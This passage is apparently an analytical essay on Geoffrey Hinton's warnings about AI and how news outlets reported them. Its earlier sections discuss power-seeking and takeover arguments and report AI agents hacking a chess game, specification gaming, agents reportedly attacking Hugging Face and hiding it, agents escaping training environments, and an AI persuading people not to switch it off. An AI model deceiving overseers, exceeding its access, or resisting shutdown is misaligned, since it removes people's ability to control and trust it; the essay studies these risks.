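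In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) worked out a much more general version, in which an agent with random goals faces a sequence of choices and chance events. Tarsney concluded that the idea has "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much. If one option led to money and another to information, an observer might have to know the agent's goals to tell which offered more power. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, since it could then bring about whichever outcome it liked. This fits Hinton's argument, which was about such an agent. But developers train AI systems rather than giving them random goals, and Tarsney was unsure how hard it will be to train away a tendency to seek power.

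Hinton's argument is most vulnerable to a distinction that Thorstad (2026) drew in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* between three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Thorstad observed that money would help with many of a philosopher's goals too, but it doesn't follow that the philosopher would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because most people also care about other people and the law. At EmTech, Hinton went from the weakest claim to the strongest in two sentences, saying that control is a good subgoal and then that people would be in trouble if AI systems "get carried away" with it. He needed to explain why they would get carried away.

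One explanation is that a system might follow its instructions too literally. Thorstad doubted this and gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. By September 2026 Hinton partly agreed. He said in an interview reported by Ma that a moderately intelligent system told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that nobody meant this.

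He still did not feel safe, because understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A fraudster, for example, understands what the victim wants but doesn't care about it. Hinton said the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them." Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is therefore limited evidence, since a model can answer a question about ethics correctly and still behave differently in the middle of a long task.

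How systems behave during tasks is therefore better evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents played chess against a powerful program and occasionally hacked the game to improve their position, especially when the researchers had told them that they could not win by normal play. Telling them this comes close to inviting them to hack the game. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. For example, an agent that lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see put a bucket over its head. The review found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking and suggested that the systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough. That may be so, but a theory that can so easily explain the absence of evidence still needs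 some positive evidence.

Some evidence came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents made a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton noted that people had told the agents to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents worked out how to collaborate and then conspired to hide what they had done. Ma reported that OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, including some after it had added safeguards. These agents sought access that nobody had given them while doing a task people had set. That supports Thorstad's middle claim but falls well short of supporting the strongest, because the agents were not trying to rule anyone. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a thesis that holds in some circumstances and needs testing in each, which fits the record so far.

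Hinton told The Spectator that evolution could also lead to the same result. If several very capable systems competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being nice to people might not help it do so. But companies decide how many copies of a model to run. Natural selection among AI systems could begin only once some of them were copying themselves without permission, so this argument assumes that people have already lost a good deal of control.

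### Manipulation and containment

Heaven told Hinton that when a chatbot made him uncomfortable, he just closed his laptop. Hinton answered that a much smarter system would not make Heaven uncomfortable. Having learned from every novel and from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote", it would manipulate people without their noticing, just as a parent can ask a two-year-old whether he wants the peas or the cauliflower without the child realizing he could refuse both. Hinton said that AI systems that cannot pull levers "can certainly get us to pull levers." He added that a person can invade a building in Washington without going there, by manipulating other people, evidently referring to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

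The Capitol example shows that words can move a crowd to violence, but not that an AI system could do the same, since the crowd already knew and trusted the politicians it listened to. Having read Machiavelli is also weak evidence that a system can persuade people, because people can study politics without becoming good at winning votes. In 2023 the fourth premise rested on little more than the idea that smarter speakers are more persuasive.

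Manipulation also matters less to the argument now. Hinton included it to explain how an AI system without access to machinery could still achieve its goals, but he expected people to provide that access. He said at EmTech that AI systems can write programs and that people would certainly let them run those programs, which people have since done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited software and did not have to persuade anyone to help them.

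Hinton questioned whether people could contain a system that sought control. When Heaven asked why developers couldn't build in guard rails, Hinton compared them to rules that a two-year-old makes for his father because he dislikes some of the things his father does. The father could probably live with the rules and still do what he wanted. Hinton also challenged The Spectator's interviewer to name a less intelligent thing that controls a more intelligent one. He ruled out Covid because the virus harms people but doesn't control what they do. The only example he knew was a baby controlling its mother, but the gap in intelligence there is small, and the mother can't stand the baby's crying.

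A dull jailer can hold a brilliant prisoner because the jailer has the walls and the keys. The two-year-old's rules fail because he has neither, but people own the computers that AI runs on and the power stations that supply them. Hinton accepted that this would give people some protection at first, saying that AI systems might keep humans around for a while "to keep the power stations running". He was less convincing about the off switch. When Heaven and The Spectator each suggested unplugging a dangerous system, Hinton answered with a line from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His other remarks, taken together, give a serious answer. A model survives the loss of its hardware if a copy of its connection strengths exists elsewhere, and competing companies and governments will not want to switch off something so useful. The escapes of 2026 are more worrying than the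 joke, because the agents broke out of training environments that were supposed to be secure.

The fifth premise also depends on the third. Hinton's claim in Toronto Life that people had no chance of keeping control applied only if AI systems "want control". *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), a summary for a talk at MIT, argues that people could probably not stop a superintelligence that wanted to take over, so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to.

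By 2025 Hinton had a tentative answer, based on his one exception. He proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care for people as a mother cares for her baby. Shein reports in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* that he acknowledged the idea was still theoretical but called it the only good outcome. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. Maternal instincts evolved over millions of years, and nobody yet knows how to build them into a machine.

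### Aidan Gomez's objection

Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, told the Associated Press that such fears were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. In a story Fortune ran on the day of the EmTech talk, he said they relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Gomez ran the AI company Cohere, so he had a commercial reason to calm people down, but Hinton had invested in Cohere and shared that financial interest.

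Gomez's example was a model that gets hold of nuclear weapons and causes an extinction. Hinton had not predicted that in any of the three interviews, and he was talking about future systems, so the limits of the 2023 models did not show that he was wrong. But Gomez's objection to the leaps in the argument was reasonable, because a chain of premises is less likely to be true than any one of them, and the probability falls quickly as premises are added. The table assumes that each premise is equally likely, given the ones before it. The last column leaves out the premise about manipulation because it covers a system that already has direct access to computers.

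| Probability of each premise | All five premises | Without manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 6% |
| 65% | 12% | 18% |
| 80% | 33% | 41% |
| 90% | 59% | 66% |

Hinton did not do this calculation in May 2023. When The Spectator pressed him for the odds that AI would wipe out billions of people, he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal: anyone who has two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50%. Applying that rule to the conclusion gives 50%, but applying it to each of the five premises and multiplying gives about 3%. Lichtenberg reported that by 2026 Hinton put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Someone who thought each premise about 65% or 70% likely, and assumed that a takeover would cause extinction, would get roughly the same estimate.

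So a person can find every step of Hinton's argument more likely than not and still expect people to stay in control. But a low probability isn't enough to dismiss the danger, since few people would board an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing. To dismiss it, Gomez would have had to say which of the leaps was nearly impossible.

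## How the four worries differ, and which one Hinton put first

A takeover would need AI systems more capable than people, while people already use today's systems for fraud and propaganda. Hinton's worries differ in other ways too, and the table compares them on five questions.

| Question | Misuse | False content | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intention causes the harm? | A bad actor's | A propagandist's if it is disinformation; nobody's if it is a general flood of fakes | Usually nobody's, since employers want to save money | Nobody's, since the system seeks power as a step towards a goal people gave it |
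| Does it need AI smarter than people? | No | No | Not for some office jobs, but probably for mass unemployment | Yes for a lasting takeover, no for smaller escapes |
| When could it happen? | Now | Now | Now for some jobs | Nobody knows; in 2025 Hinton guessed 10 to 20 years for superintelligence |
| What kind of remedy fits? | Treaties, policing and specific safeguards | Labels and criminal penalties | A fairer division of the gains | Research on AI that never wants control |
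| Do rival states share an interest in preventing it? | Seldom, though they do for new viruses | No | It is mainly a matter for each state | Yes |

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than people at almost everything. Hinton gave the date in a June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast The Diary of a CEO (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He added that superintelligence might come sooner, or might be 50 years away.

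In a July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said that apart from takeover "each threat has a different specific fix". For example, some companies make biological or chemical sequences ordered over the internet, and he wanted governments to require them to check that they are not making a dangerous virus. That rule would not help people who lose their jobs, as a basic income might. He had no fix for takeover, but proposed international research institutes to look for one.

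### Would rival states cooperate?

Hinton thought that the threat of an AI takeover, unlike the other dangers, gave rival countries a shared reason to cooperate. A superintelligence that seized control would take it from the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, so all of them would want to prevent it. He said the Cold War powers, although enemies, had worked together to avoid nuclear war for the same reason. He grew more confident in this argument within a week. In his EmTech talk on 3 May 2023, according to Coconote's transcript, he called agreement between the US and China his "one hope" and said only that people might get cooperation. On 9 May, without giving a new reason, he told Amanpour and Company that "we will get collaboration between all the companies and all the countries".

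He later explained the general rule behind it to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Countries cooperate when their interests align and compete when they conflict. Cyber attacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons set countries against each other, since each can gain by using them on the rest. New viruses do not, so he now expects cooperation on them as well as on takeover. He had earlier told Bartlett that a government that released a virus would have to fear retaliation, and that the virus might spread to its own people. A small cult might not care about either, which gives governments a common enemy.

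Hinton also told the EmTech audience that countries would use AI in weapons, and that for that reason alone governments would not stop developing it. The difficulty is that if more powerful AI brings a takeover closer, each government is adding to a danger it wants to avoid.

This can happen even if every leader dreads a takeover, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two rival states each choose whether to race ahead with AI or hold back. Each state that races adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a takeover, in which both states would lose 100. If only one races, it gains 8 from its military lead and its rival loses 8. The table gives the expected result for one of the states.

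| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −13 |
| State races | +3 | −10 |

Racing leaves a state 3 better off whatever its rival does, so both race and end up at −10, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if each racer adds 10 percentage points to the risk. Racing then gives −2, compared with 0 for holding back, if the rival holds back, and −20, compared with −18, if the rival races. Both states therefore hold back without a treaty. The tipping point is 8 percentage points, where the extra danger cancels out the military gain. A shared fear of takeover leads to restraint only if each government believes its own programme adds substantially to the danger.

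Hinton's comparison with nuclear war still holds up fairly well, because the Cold War powers did not stop making warheads either. They cooperated on narrower matters, such as limits on testing and a hotline between their leaders. Hinton's proposal to Zhao was similarly narrow. Each country would have a research institute with access to that country's smartest AI. The institutes would test ways of making AI not want to take over and tell one another which ones worked, without revealing how their best systems worked. Governments could then go on competing over everything else, including weapons. So Hinton did not contradict himself when he predicted both that states would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover and that none of them would stop.

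But the plan depends on the assumption that making AI safe is "more or less independent" of making it smarter, as Hinton put it to Zhao. That is doubtful, since a method that makes a system reliably do what its owners intend would also make it a better product and a better weapon. Armies would also be awkward partners. They have no use for a robot that cares about everybody if they need it to kill people, so military systems might be the ones left without the safeguard. Hinton complained to Bartlett that Europe's AI regulations exempt military uses, and that governments will regulate companies and people but not themselves. He also distinguished AI from the atomic bomb, which was "only good for one thing" and obviously dangerous.

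By December 2025 he no longer expected the United States to take part while Donald Trump was in power. He told Zhao that some European countries, Singapore, South Korea and perhaps China might start without it. Even by his account, then, a shared interest is not enough, because leaders also have to understand the danger and be willing to work with rivals. His May 2023 forecast was too confident, but he had a good reason to think that talks about AI takeover stand a better chance than talks about fake videos.

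### Cases that fit more than one heading

Hinton described a "nightmare scenario" to the BBC in which a leader like Putin lets robots set their own subgoals and they come to want more power. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, also reported it. The scenario combines two harms, and either can occur without the other. If the robots never seek power, Putin still has an army that kills Ukrainians. If a well-meaning company lets an AI system set its own subgoals to get useful work done, the system may still seek power.

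In the takeover scenario, Putin's only role is to let machines set subgoals, and it soon became clear that this did not require a bad actor. On 3 May, Hinton told the EmTech audience that AI systems could almost do this already, in versions of ChatGPT that call on ChatGPT. By July 2025, he was telling Thompson that anyone who makes an AI agent needs to give it this ability. Ma reported in September 2026 that Hinton still thought someone like Putin could give an AI harmful goals, but that the AI might want to get rid of people "even if it's not a bad actor".

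Bad actors could still make a takeover more likely, by skipping precautions or by training a hostile system on purpose. Hinton told Thompson that the most powerful AI systems should therefore be benevolent, so that they can keep control of the hostile ones "because we won't be able to". This would address both misuse and takeover, but the benevolent systems would have to stay ahead of everyone else's, which is an argument for racing, and people would depend on machines they could not overrule.

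Manipulating voters is harder to classify. Hinton told Bartlett that anyone who wanted to corrupt an election would gather as much data as possible about each voter and send messages that the voter would find convincing, for example telling them not to vote. An AI system seeking power could use the same data and messages, and voters might never know whether a person or an AI was behind them.

Suppose a party tells an AI agent to win an election, and the agent decides on its own that the easiest way is to lie to the other side's supporters about where to vote. This is a small loss of control if the party would have stopped the lie, and misuse if the party knew about it and let it continue. Outsiders may never find out which it was, and the party has a strong reason to blame the software. A law that made the party responsible for whatever its agent did would cover both cases.

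Such a law would not help if an AI system were acting for itself. It might then need to persuade only the one person in charge of its off switch. Hinton told Zhao that a much smarter AI would explain to that person that the electricity would fail and the world would starve if it were switched off.

Autonomous weapons belong under misuse when they work as their designers intended. InnovationLeader (2023) reported from Collision, a technology conference in Toronto in June 2023, that Hinton expected battle robots to be "very nasty, scary stuff" even if they were not superintelligent and had no intentions of their own. Two years later, when Bartlett suggested that the risk was of robots malfunctioning, Hinton corrected him. He said that robots that did exactly what their builders wanted would let big countries invade small ones more often, because there would be fewer dead soldiers whose families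 would protest.

But Hinton also told Thompson that battle robots would obviously have self-preservation built in. Other AI systems would have to work out that they can't finish a task unless they survive, whereas an armed robot would aim to survive from the start. The same robot could therefore be both a tool of misuse and an early step towards loss of control.

A remedy for one of these dangers can also make the other worse. Perfect obedience would prevent the robots from taking over, but it would make them an ideal army for an aggressor. Hinton made a related point to Zhao when he said that, because people's values conflict, asking AI to align with human values is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles.

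One danger can also make another more likely. Hinton told Bartlett that a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people would probably use a virus, and said there were "combinatorially many" risks of this mixed kind. In the worst case he described to Zhao, mass joblessness causes unrest and encourages fascism in the West, and people also develop AI too fast to control it. Each of the four worries could still come true without the others, and solving one would leave the rest.

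### Which danger Hinton put first, 2023 to 2026

Hinton's statements about which danger comes first seem to conflict, partly because "first" can mean the soonest, the worst or the most neglected. Metz's article of 1 May 2023 ordered the worries by time. False content was Hinton's immediate concern, the upheaval in the job market would come later, and the threat to humanity was further off. Someone could accept that order and still think the most distant danger is the worst. Metz, rather than Hinton, may also have chosen the order.

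In the interviews that followed, Hinton kept bringing the conversation back to takeover. When a man at EmTech asked about job losses over the next few years, Hinton began by saying that he was sounding the alarm about AI systems taking control. Two days later, in the PBS interview by Bennett and Cuevas, he briefly named the other dangers before calling takeover "a different risk". On 9 May he called it "a very different threat from many other threats, which are also severe". When Sreenivasan suggested that the genie was out of the bottle, Hinton asked whether he meant the genie of fake news. He then answered the question, adding that fake news was "not the main thing" he was talking about.

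On PBS, Hinton said he was concentrating on takeover because many other people were already talking about the other risks and because states might cooperate on this one. These reasons concern where his own efforts would do the most good, not how serious fake news or unemployment are, and he told Bennett that the other concerns were very important. He did not claim in these interviews that takeover was the nearest or most likely danger.

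InnovationLeader's account of the Collision talk lists six dangers in this order: bias and discrimination, battle robots, unemployment, echo chambers, fake news and existential risk. That order is poor evidence of how Hinton ranked them. He is unlikely to have feared bias most, since he called it relatively easy to fix, saying a new system need only be significantly less biased than what it replaces. Existential risk came last, but he argued that it was "not just science fiction". He also complained that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for every one who was trying to stop it from taking over.

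Two journalists emphasised other worries that autumn. After Hinton's October interview with the CBS programme 60 Minutes, Hogg (2023) wrote in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* that Hinton's biggest worry "right now" was the labour market, with military uses a worry for the longer run. This ranks the worries by urgency, and Hogg quoted no remark in which Hinton placed jobs above takeover. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of the New Yorker, who had visited Hinton at home, thought he was less worried about job loss than about chaos as bad people learned to use the technology. Yet in the recorded interview Hinton said it was the existential threat that had made him feel he needed to speak out. He also called bad actors and the subgoals AI sets for itself "very distinct" sources of worry with "quite different solutions".

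Thompson recalled Hinton expressing serious concern to him in 2024 about inequality, battle robots and unaligned AI, with no ranking among them. Hinton explained his emphasis most fully to Bartlett in June 2025, when he distinguished "two completely different kinds of risk". He said that misuse accounted for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones, but that he talked mainly about AI deciding it does not need people, because so many people asked whether that was a real risk.

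Hinton's precautions were against the short-term dangers rather than a takeover. He had divided his savings and his children's among three Canadian banks in case a cyber attack brought one down. He described this as one of the few ways fear had radically changed what he did.

A month later he told Thompson that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at about 20%, though he called such numbers gut feelings. That averages about 1.1% a year, but Hinton would presumably expect the risk to start lower and rise as AI improves. So takeover could be very unlikely this year and still be the worst danger on his list, while cyber attacks happen every day but kill almost none of their victims. Severity no longer set takeover apart as clearly as it had in 2023, though, because Hinton now also feared that "one crazy guy with a grudge" could use AI to create a virus and try to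 destroy the world.

In December 2025 Zhao asked Hinton what truth he had most wanted to tell when he left Google. Hinton replied that the risks from bad actors misusing AI were "more urgent", but that he had wanted to warn about takeover because people did not seem to understand it very well. He was recalling his motives more than two years later, and hindsight may have changed how he described them. But his answer agrees with what he told PBS in the week his departure became public, and there is little sign that he changed his mind in between.

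Hinton's sense of how much time was left did change. After a Senate briefing in September 2026, he told reporters that Congress might have only one year to impose safety measures, according to Ma. In early November, Booth (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton had warned AI could cause a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. Booth also reported Hinton's view that people might turn out to have been better off without AI, though Hinton had already told Rothman in 2023 that it was "not unreasonable" to think so.

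Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, described the coming incident as a Chernobyl-style catastrophe. A blackout like this could be misuse, if hackers caused it on purpose, or loss of control, if AI agents caused it while doing another task. In either case, the power would come back on. The comparison with Chernobyl suggests an accident, since that reactor exploded during a safety test.

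Hinton's latest statements are mostly about takeover. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both used the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in mid-November to warn about the alignment problem and the shrinking time to solve it. A few days later, Kennedy (2026) asked Hinton in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* whether AI might exterminate mankind. Hinton said there was "a significant chance of that", and that people were "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

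As in 2023, those are judgments about how severe and how neglected the risks are. But AI takeover no longer lacks attention. Senators invite Hinton to brief them, and Ma reported that OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's calls to slow the development of the most advanced models. Hinton now complains about how little work people are doing to prevent a takeover.

Kennedy also reported that Hinton thinks AI systems are close to developing their own successors without human help. In 2023 Hinton could treat misuse as the urgent danger and takeover as a more distant one. If he is right about the timing, takeover is becoming urgent too, and it matters less which measure he uses to rank them.

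## What the New York Times reported and what the headlines made of it

Many newsrooms first learned of Hinton's worries from Cade Metz's New York Times article of 1 May 2023 and quoted it without interviewing Hinton themselves, so anything unclear in it was likely to spread.

### How Metz ordered the dangers

Metz went through the dangers twice, in the same order. In the sixth of 27 paragraphs, he described a common fear in the industry that generative AI, which produces text and images, could already spread misinformation, might soon threaten jobs, and "somewhere down the line" might be a risk to humanity. In the 20th to 22nd paragraphs, he reported that Hinton's own "immediate concern" was false content, and that Hinton also worried AI would upend the job market "in time" and threaten humanity "down the road".

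Readers who got that far found three worries, each with its own paragraph and time frame. When Hinton complained about the article on Twitter, he objected to its account of why he had left Google, not to this list. Metz probably chose the order, though, since he had already used it for the industry as a whole before applying it to Hinton.

Misuse, which is on neither list, comes up in the seventh paragraph, where Hinton says it is "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using AI for "bad things". The quotation directly follows the sentence about a risk to humanity, which suggests that bad actors might use AI to end humanity. But Hinton could equally have been talking about misinformation, which Metz had mentioned three sentences earlier. Metz did not report what he had asked Hinton, so readers had to guess which danger he meant.

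The article is weakest on the long-term threat. Metz wrote that future systems could endanger humanity because they "often learn unexpected behavior" from the data they analyse, and that this becomes a problem as people let AI systems write and run their own code. He added that Hinton feared the day when killer robots become real.

None of this explains why an AI system would try to take control. Unexpected behaviour could be almost anything, including a chatbot insulting its users, and developers can often correct it once they notice. Being able to run its own code doesn't give a system a reason to do damage, even though it provides the means. Killer robots are mainly a danger of misuse. Metz left out the argument that power is a useful subgoal, from which readers could have learned which unexpected behaviour to fear and why a system might resist correction.

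Two paragraphs later Metz reported that many other experts call "this threat" hypothetical. It is hard to tell which threat he means, because the paragraph in between is about machines becoming smarter than people, and the one before that ends with killer robots. Readers who had not seen an argument for a takeover had little reason to disagree with those experts. But Metz may not have heard the argument himself. Hinton explained subgoals to the BBC and the Spectator on 1 May, but nothing in the article shows that he had explained them to Metz, who interviewed him in the last week of April.

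The article also doesn't distinguish between the remedies for Hinton's separate worries. Hinton told Metz that developers should hold off on building larger systems until they know "whether they can control it". That is sensible advice about a takeover, but it wouldn't protect translators' jobs, because a model that is fully under control can still replace them.

The San Juan Daily Star, a newspaper in Puerto Rico, reprinted Metz's article without seven consecutive paragraphs, including all three that listed Hinton's worries. The reprint kept the industry's list of worries, but the only specific dangers it still attributed to Hinton were bad actors and "robot soldiers", which are both misuse. Reporters usually put what matters most near the top so that editors can cut from further down, and the paragraphs that separated Hinton's worries from one another were in the last third of the original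 article.

### The "bad actors" quotation and Fortune's "because"

The Times, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) all quoted Hinton's words about bad actors correctly, but they placed the quotation in different contexts, which changed its apparent meaning. *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to warn of the tech's dangers* (2023), an AFP story published by The Star, puts it after a sentence about competition between technology companies "risking jobs and spreading misinformation". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) puts it after Hinton's remarks on fake images. Readers could therefore take the "bad things" to mean the end of humanity in the Times, lost jobs and misinformation in the AFP story, and fake images in the DW article.

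AFP did get another quotation wrong. It reported that Hinton had told the Times that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". In the Times those words come from the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed, as AFP noted at the end of the same story. DW, which credited AFP and Reuters, repeated the mistake, and the South China Morning Post printed it with AFP's text. The mistake is understandable because Metz quoted the letter immediately after the line about bad actors. Hinton might well have agreed with the phrase, but it is much vaguer than any of the fears he described to Metz.

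Fortune went further by giving Hinton a reason for his regret. On the afternoon of 1 May, Prakash (2023) reported the Times interview in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. The headline went on to say that Hinton "regrets his life's work because it can be hard to stop" bad actors, and the opening paragraph said that he regretted his work "because of how A.I. could be misused".

The Times article contains no such "because". Metz explained that Hinton had quit to speak about the risks of AI in general, and then wrote that "a part of him" regretted his life's work. Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, comes next. The line about bad actors appears only after two paragraphs about the industry. Prakash put the bad actors first and the excuse second, with only the credit to the Times between them, so the excuse reads as Hinton's way of consoling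 himself about misuse.

This was a reasonable guess. Someone who regrets helping to build a technology presumably regrets the harm it may do, and bad actors were the first danger Metz quoted Hinton describing. But Hinton could just as well have regretted helping to build machines that might escape human control, and Metz didn't say which. On 2 May Taylor reported the guess as fact, writing in Fortune that Hinton had told the Times he regretted his life's work because people might misuse AI. The article's headline was about AI seeking power, so a reader would have thought that this was the danger keeping Hinton awake, but that he felt guilty about misuse.

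### One Associated Press text, two headlines

On 3 May the Associated Press (AP) sent out a story by David Hamilton, based mainly on Hinton's interview with MIT Technology Review. AP's headline, which WHYY kept, was "4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton". A day later Fortune published the same text under a headline that mentioned only one danger, "The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans ..." (Hamilton, 2023).

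The text has four subheads, and it would be natural to take them for the four dangers.

| Subhead | What comes under it | Is it a danger? |
|---|---|---|
| "It's all about the neural networks" | How many connections brains and AI models have | No, it is background |
| "AI may already be smarter than us" | How fast models learn and share knowledge | Not in itself, though it is a premise of the takeover argument |
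| "Wars and rumors of wars" | Election misinformation and Putin's robots | Yes, misuse |
| "A shortage of solutions" | A treaty on AI weapons | No, it is a possible remedy |

A generous reader could still count four worries: smarter machines, corrupted elections, wars, and a state that dominates its own citizens. The last three are all misuse, however. Job loss is missing, although Metz had given it a paragraph two days earlier, and the flood of false content appears only as misinformation about elections.

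Fortune's headline doesn't fit the text any better. Hamilton asked what smarter-than-human AI systems would do, which is the right question about a takeover. The answer was that malicious people or states "might simply co-opt them to further their own ends". This is conflation in the strict sense, because it explains one danger with the reasons for another, and readers drawn in by "How do we survive that?" would have come away believing that survival depended on stopping Putin. The answer also assumes that people could steer a system much smarter than themselves, which Hinton doubted.

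Two days later Geoff Bennett put almost the same question to Hinton on PBS, asking what smarter-than-human AI systems would do. According to the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, Hinton replied that the question was "what's going to motivate them?" He then discussed manipulation, and when Bennett asked why an AI system would want to manipulate anyone, he explained subgoals. He brought up bad actors only after Bennett asked about the people behind the technology.

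AP's story quoted only the start of that answer, in which Hinton said that Putin would not hesitate to build hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. Nguyen's Business Insider story about the same interview also included the next sentence, about not micromanaging the robots, where Hinton begins to move from misuse to loss of control. But Nguyen described subgoals as a way for machines to make larger decisions "that could potentially be used for bad", which again presents the danger as misuse.

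Something similar happened to an earlier AP story. TribLive's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) has a headline as general as the story. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* has nearly the same text, but its headline continues "'Godfather' of AI cautions misuse of AI". Only one sentence of that story covers Hinton's fear of misuse, and it begins with the statement that he "also pointed to" bad actors. The sentences before it are about machines becoming more intelligent than people, and much of the rest is about whether the main dangers are in the present or the future.

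### Fifteen headlines

The other articles in the comparison show more ways a headline can differ from its text. Korn (2023), in *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s ‘dangers’*, reported lost jobs, the difficulty of knowing what is true, and machines smarter than people as separate matters. CNN's page combines that restrained headline with a video titled, in part, "AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". The reprint of Korn's article by WHDH, a Boston television station, also quotes a 2021 speech in which Hinton called lethal autonomous weapons "much more immediate and much more terrifying" than robots taking over. Korn did not point out how much Hinton's views had changed since then.

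Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* covered false content, misuse and manipulation by AI in turn. But its summary described people using AI to "sway public opinion in wars or elections", whereas Hinton had talked about winning wars. KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'* is almost entirely about whether people could control something smarter than themselves, but the words "new tools" in its headline make it sound as if the danger came from ChatGPT, or from people using it to manipulate others.

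Three editions of the Spectator ran the same interview under different headlines. The British edition published it as *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), with a headline that continued "why I left Google", though the conversation was mostly about AI takeover. The Spectator Australia called it "We may be history", and The Spectator's American edition called it *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*.

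The table compares 15 headlines, with ellipses in the longest.

| Outlet | Date in 2023 | Headline | Worry in the headline | What the article covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, Metz | 1 May | "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead" | None in particular | False content, jobs and a threat to humanity, in order of time |
| Fortune, Prakash | 1 May | "… regrets his life's work because it can be hard to stop 'bad actors …'" | Misuse | False content and jobs, with a little on control |
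| CNN, Korn | 1 May | "AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'" | None in particular | Jobs, false content and machines smarter than people |
| BBC | 2 May | "AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google" | None in particular | Machines overtaking people, and Putin's robots setting subgoals |
| Fortune, Taylor | 2 May | "… 'nightmare scenario' where artificial intelligence begins to set itself objectives like gaining power" | Takeover | The BBC interview, plus misuse as the reason for regret |
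| DW | 2 May | "AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field" | None in particular | False content, jobs and machines smarter than people |
| Business Insider, Nguyen | Week of 1 May | "… 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis' could use AI to win wars …" | Misuse | Wars and elections, with a mention of subgoals |
| KSL | 2 May or later | "'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'" | Takeover | Whether people could control smarter machines |
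| The Christian Science Monitor | 3 May | "Heed the warning signs? 'Godfather' of AI cautions misuse of AI." | Misuse | Machines overtaking people, one sentence on misuse, and present harms such as bias |
| AP, on WHYY | 3 May | "4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton" | None in particular | Smarter machines, then misuse |
| Fortune, Hamilton | 4 May | "… he's scared tech will get smarter than humans: 'How do we survive that?'" | Takeover | The same AP text |
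| Smithsonian Magazine | Week of 1 May | "The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers" | None in particular | False content, misuse and manipulation by AI |
| PBS, Bennett and Cuevas | 5 May | "'Godfather of AI' discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society" | None in particular | Several risks in turn, then takeover at length |
| The Spectator, Lazarus | 6 May | "The godfather of AI: why I left Google" | None in particular | Mostly takeover |
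| Amanpour and Company | 9 May | "Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the 'Existential Threat' of AI" | Takeover | Takeover, with jobs and fakes as different dangers |

Eight of the 15 headlines name no particular danger, three name misuse and four name takeover. None names job loss, and none names false content as such, although Metz had called it Hinton's immediate concern. Counting two of the headlines under takeover is a judgment call. KSL's "master manipulators" could be tools used by people, and Fortune's headline of 4 May is about surviving smarter machines but doesn't mention them taking control.

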